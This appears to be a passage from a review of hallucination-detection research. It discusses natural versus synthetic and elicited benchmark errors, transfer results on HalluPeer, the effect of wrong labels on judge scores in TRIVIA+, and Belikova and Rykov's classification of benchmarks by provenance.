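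The fine-tuned judge was trained on natural errors, so unfamiliar data does not explain its lower scores. Natural errors seem to contain fewer easy cues. The prompted judge's small lead in F1 on TRIVIA+ could be due to chance, since the test had 645 answers. However, the researchers chose the fine-tuned judge's threshold on the test set, which gave that judge an advantage in the comparison.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar difference for detectors that read a model's internal states instead of evidence. A comparison of wording alone accounted for 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores on benchmarks that supply the answers, but 8% when models wrote their answers freely.

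Some surface cues do occur in natural errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. However, the labels came from a language model, which may have been biased toward labeling long answers as hallucinated.

The best evidence that training on planted errors can transfer comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. Qwen3-32B planted the errors in the training data. When other language models planted the test errors, F1 for the main detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not simply learned Qwen's style. They could still have learned features common to all the planted errors, because the error types and the procedure for planting them stayed the same.

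The researchers then tested a detector on 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. It caught all 20, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 83%. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 252, so only about 7% of its warnings were right. The detector learned something that applies to real errors, but an editor would have to read many sound reviews to find the bad ones.

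### Wrong labels in training and testing

Synthetic data often contains wrong labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* also measured the damage from such labels by replacing some of the human labels in TRIVIA+ with a language model's verdicts, annotators' minority views or random errors.

Wrong labels in the training data lowered the fine-tuned judge's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. These losses are small for a test of this size, and the judge's accuracy rose slightly when the errors were random. The results show no significant difference between random errors and errors concentrated in particular kinds of example, although according to the introduction the concentrated errors do more harm.

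Wrong labels in the test data were a more serious problem. A judge prompted with a few examples scored 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels from a language model. About a quarter of the model's labels were wrong, but the judge used much the same prompt as that model and tended to make the same mistakes. Random label errors instead lowered the judge's score to 0.613.

### Natural, elicited and synthetic benchmarks

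Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by provenance, meaning how the hallucinations got there:

- Natural benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, collect the errors that models make during an ordinary task.
- Semi-natural benchmarks elicit errors by making them more likely. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the text a model needs to answer the question.
- Synthetic benchmarks, such as HaluEval, create the errors or the misleading evidence directly.

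Each type of benchmark has a different mix of errors. Natural benchmarks come closest to real use, but their error rates vary between models and tasks. Elicited errors are genuine, but they overrepresent whatever failure the setup encourages. Synthetic benchmarks can include rare errors as often as common ones, but judges may learn shortcuts from them.

A benchmark's type is not always clear. The answers in TRIVIA+ are natural, but to find more hallucinations, the researchers selected questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the correct one. The benchmark's 35% hallucination rate is therefore not an estimate of how often models hallucinate.

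Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together:

*S*(*d*; *B*) = E[μ(*ŷ*, *y*)].

Here *d* is the detector, *B* the benchmark, *y* the correct label and *ŷ* the detector's output after conversion to the benchmark's format. μ is the metric, and E averages over the benchmark's examples. Changing the examples, the labels, the conversion or the metric changes the score, even if the detector stays the same.

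By this definition, ME-FEVER is synthetic, because a language model wrote most of its evidence to be useless or misleading. HALU-J's 0.91 on ME-FEVER is its accuracy at sorting short claims into three labels. Another fine-tuned version of Mistral scored 0.663 on TRIVIA+, but that is an F1 score over two labels for whole answers, so HALU-J's higher number doesn't show that it is the better judge. Finding out would require running both on the same natural errors.
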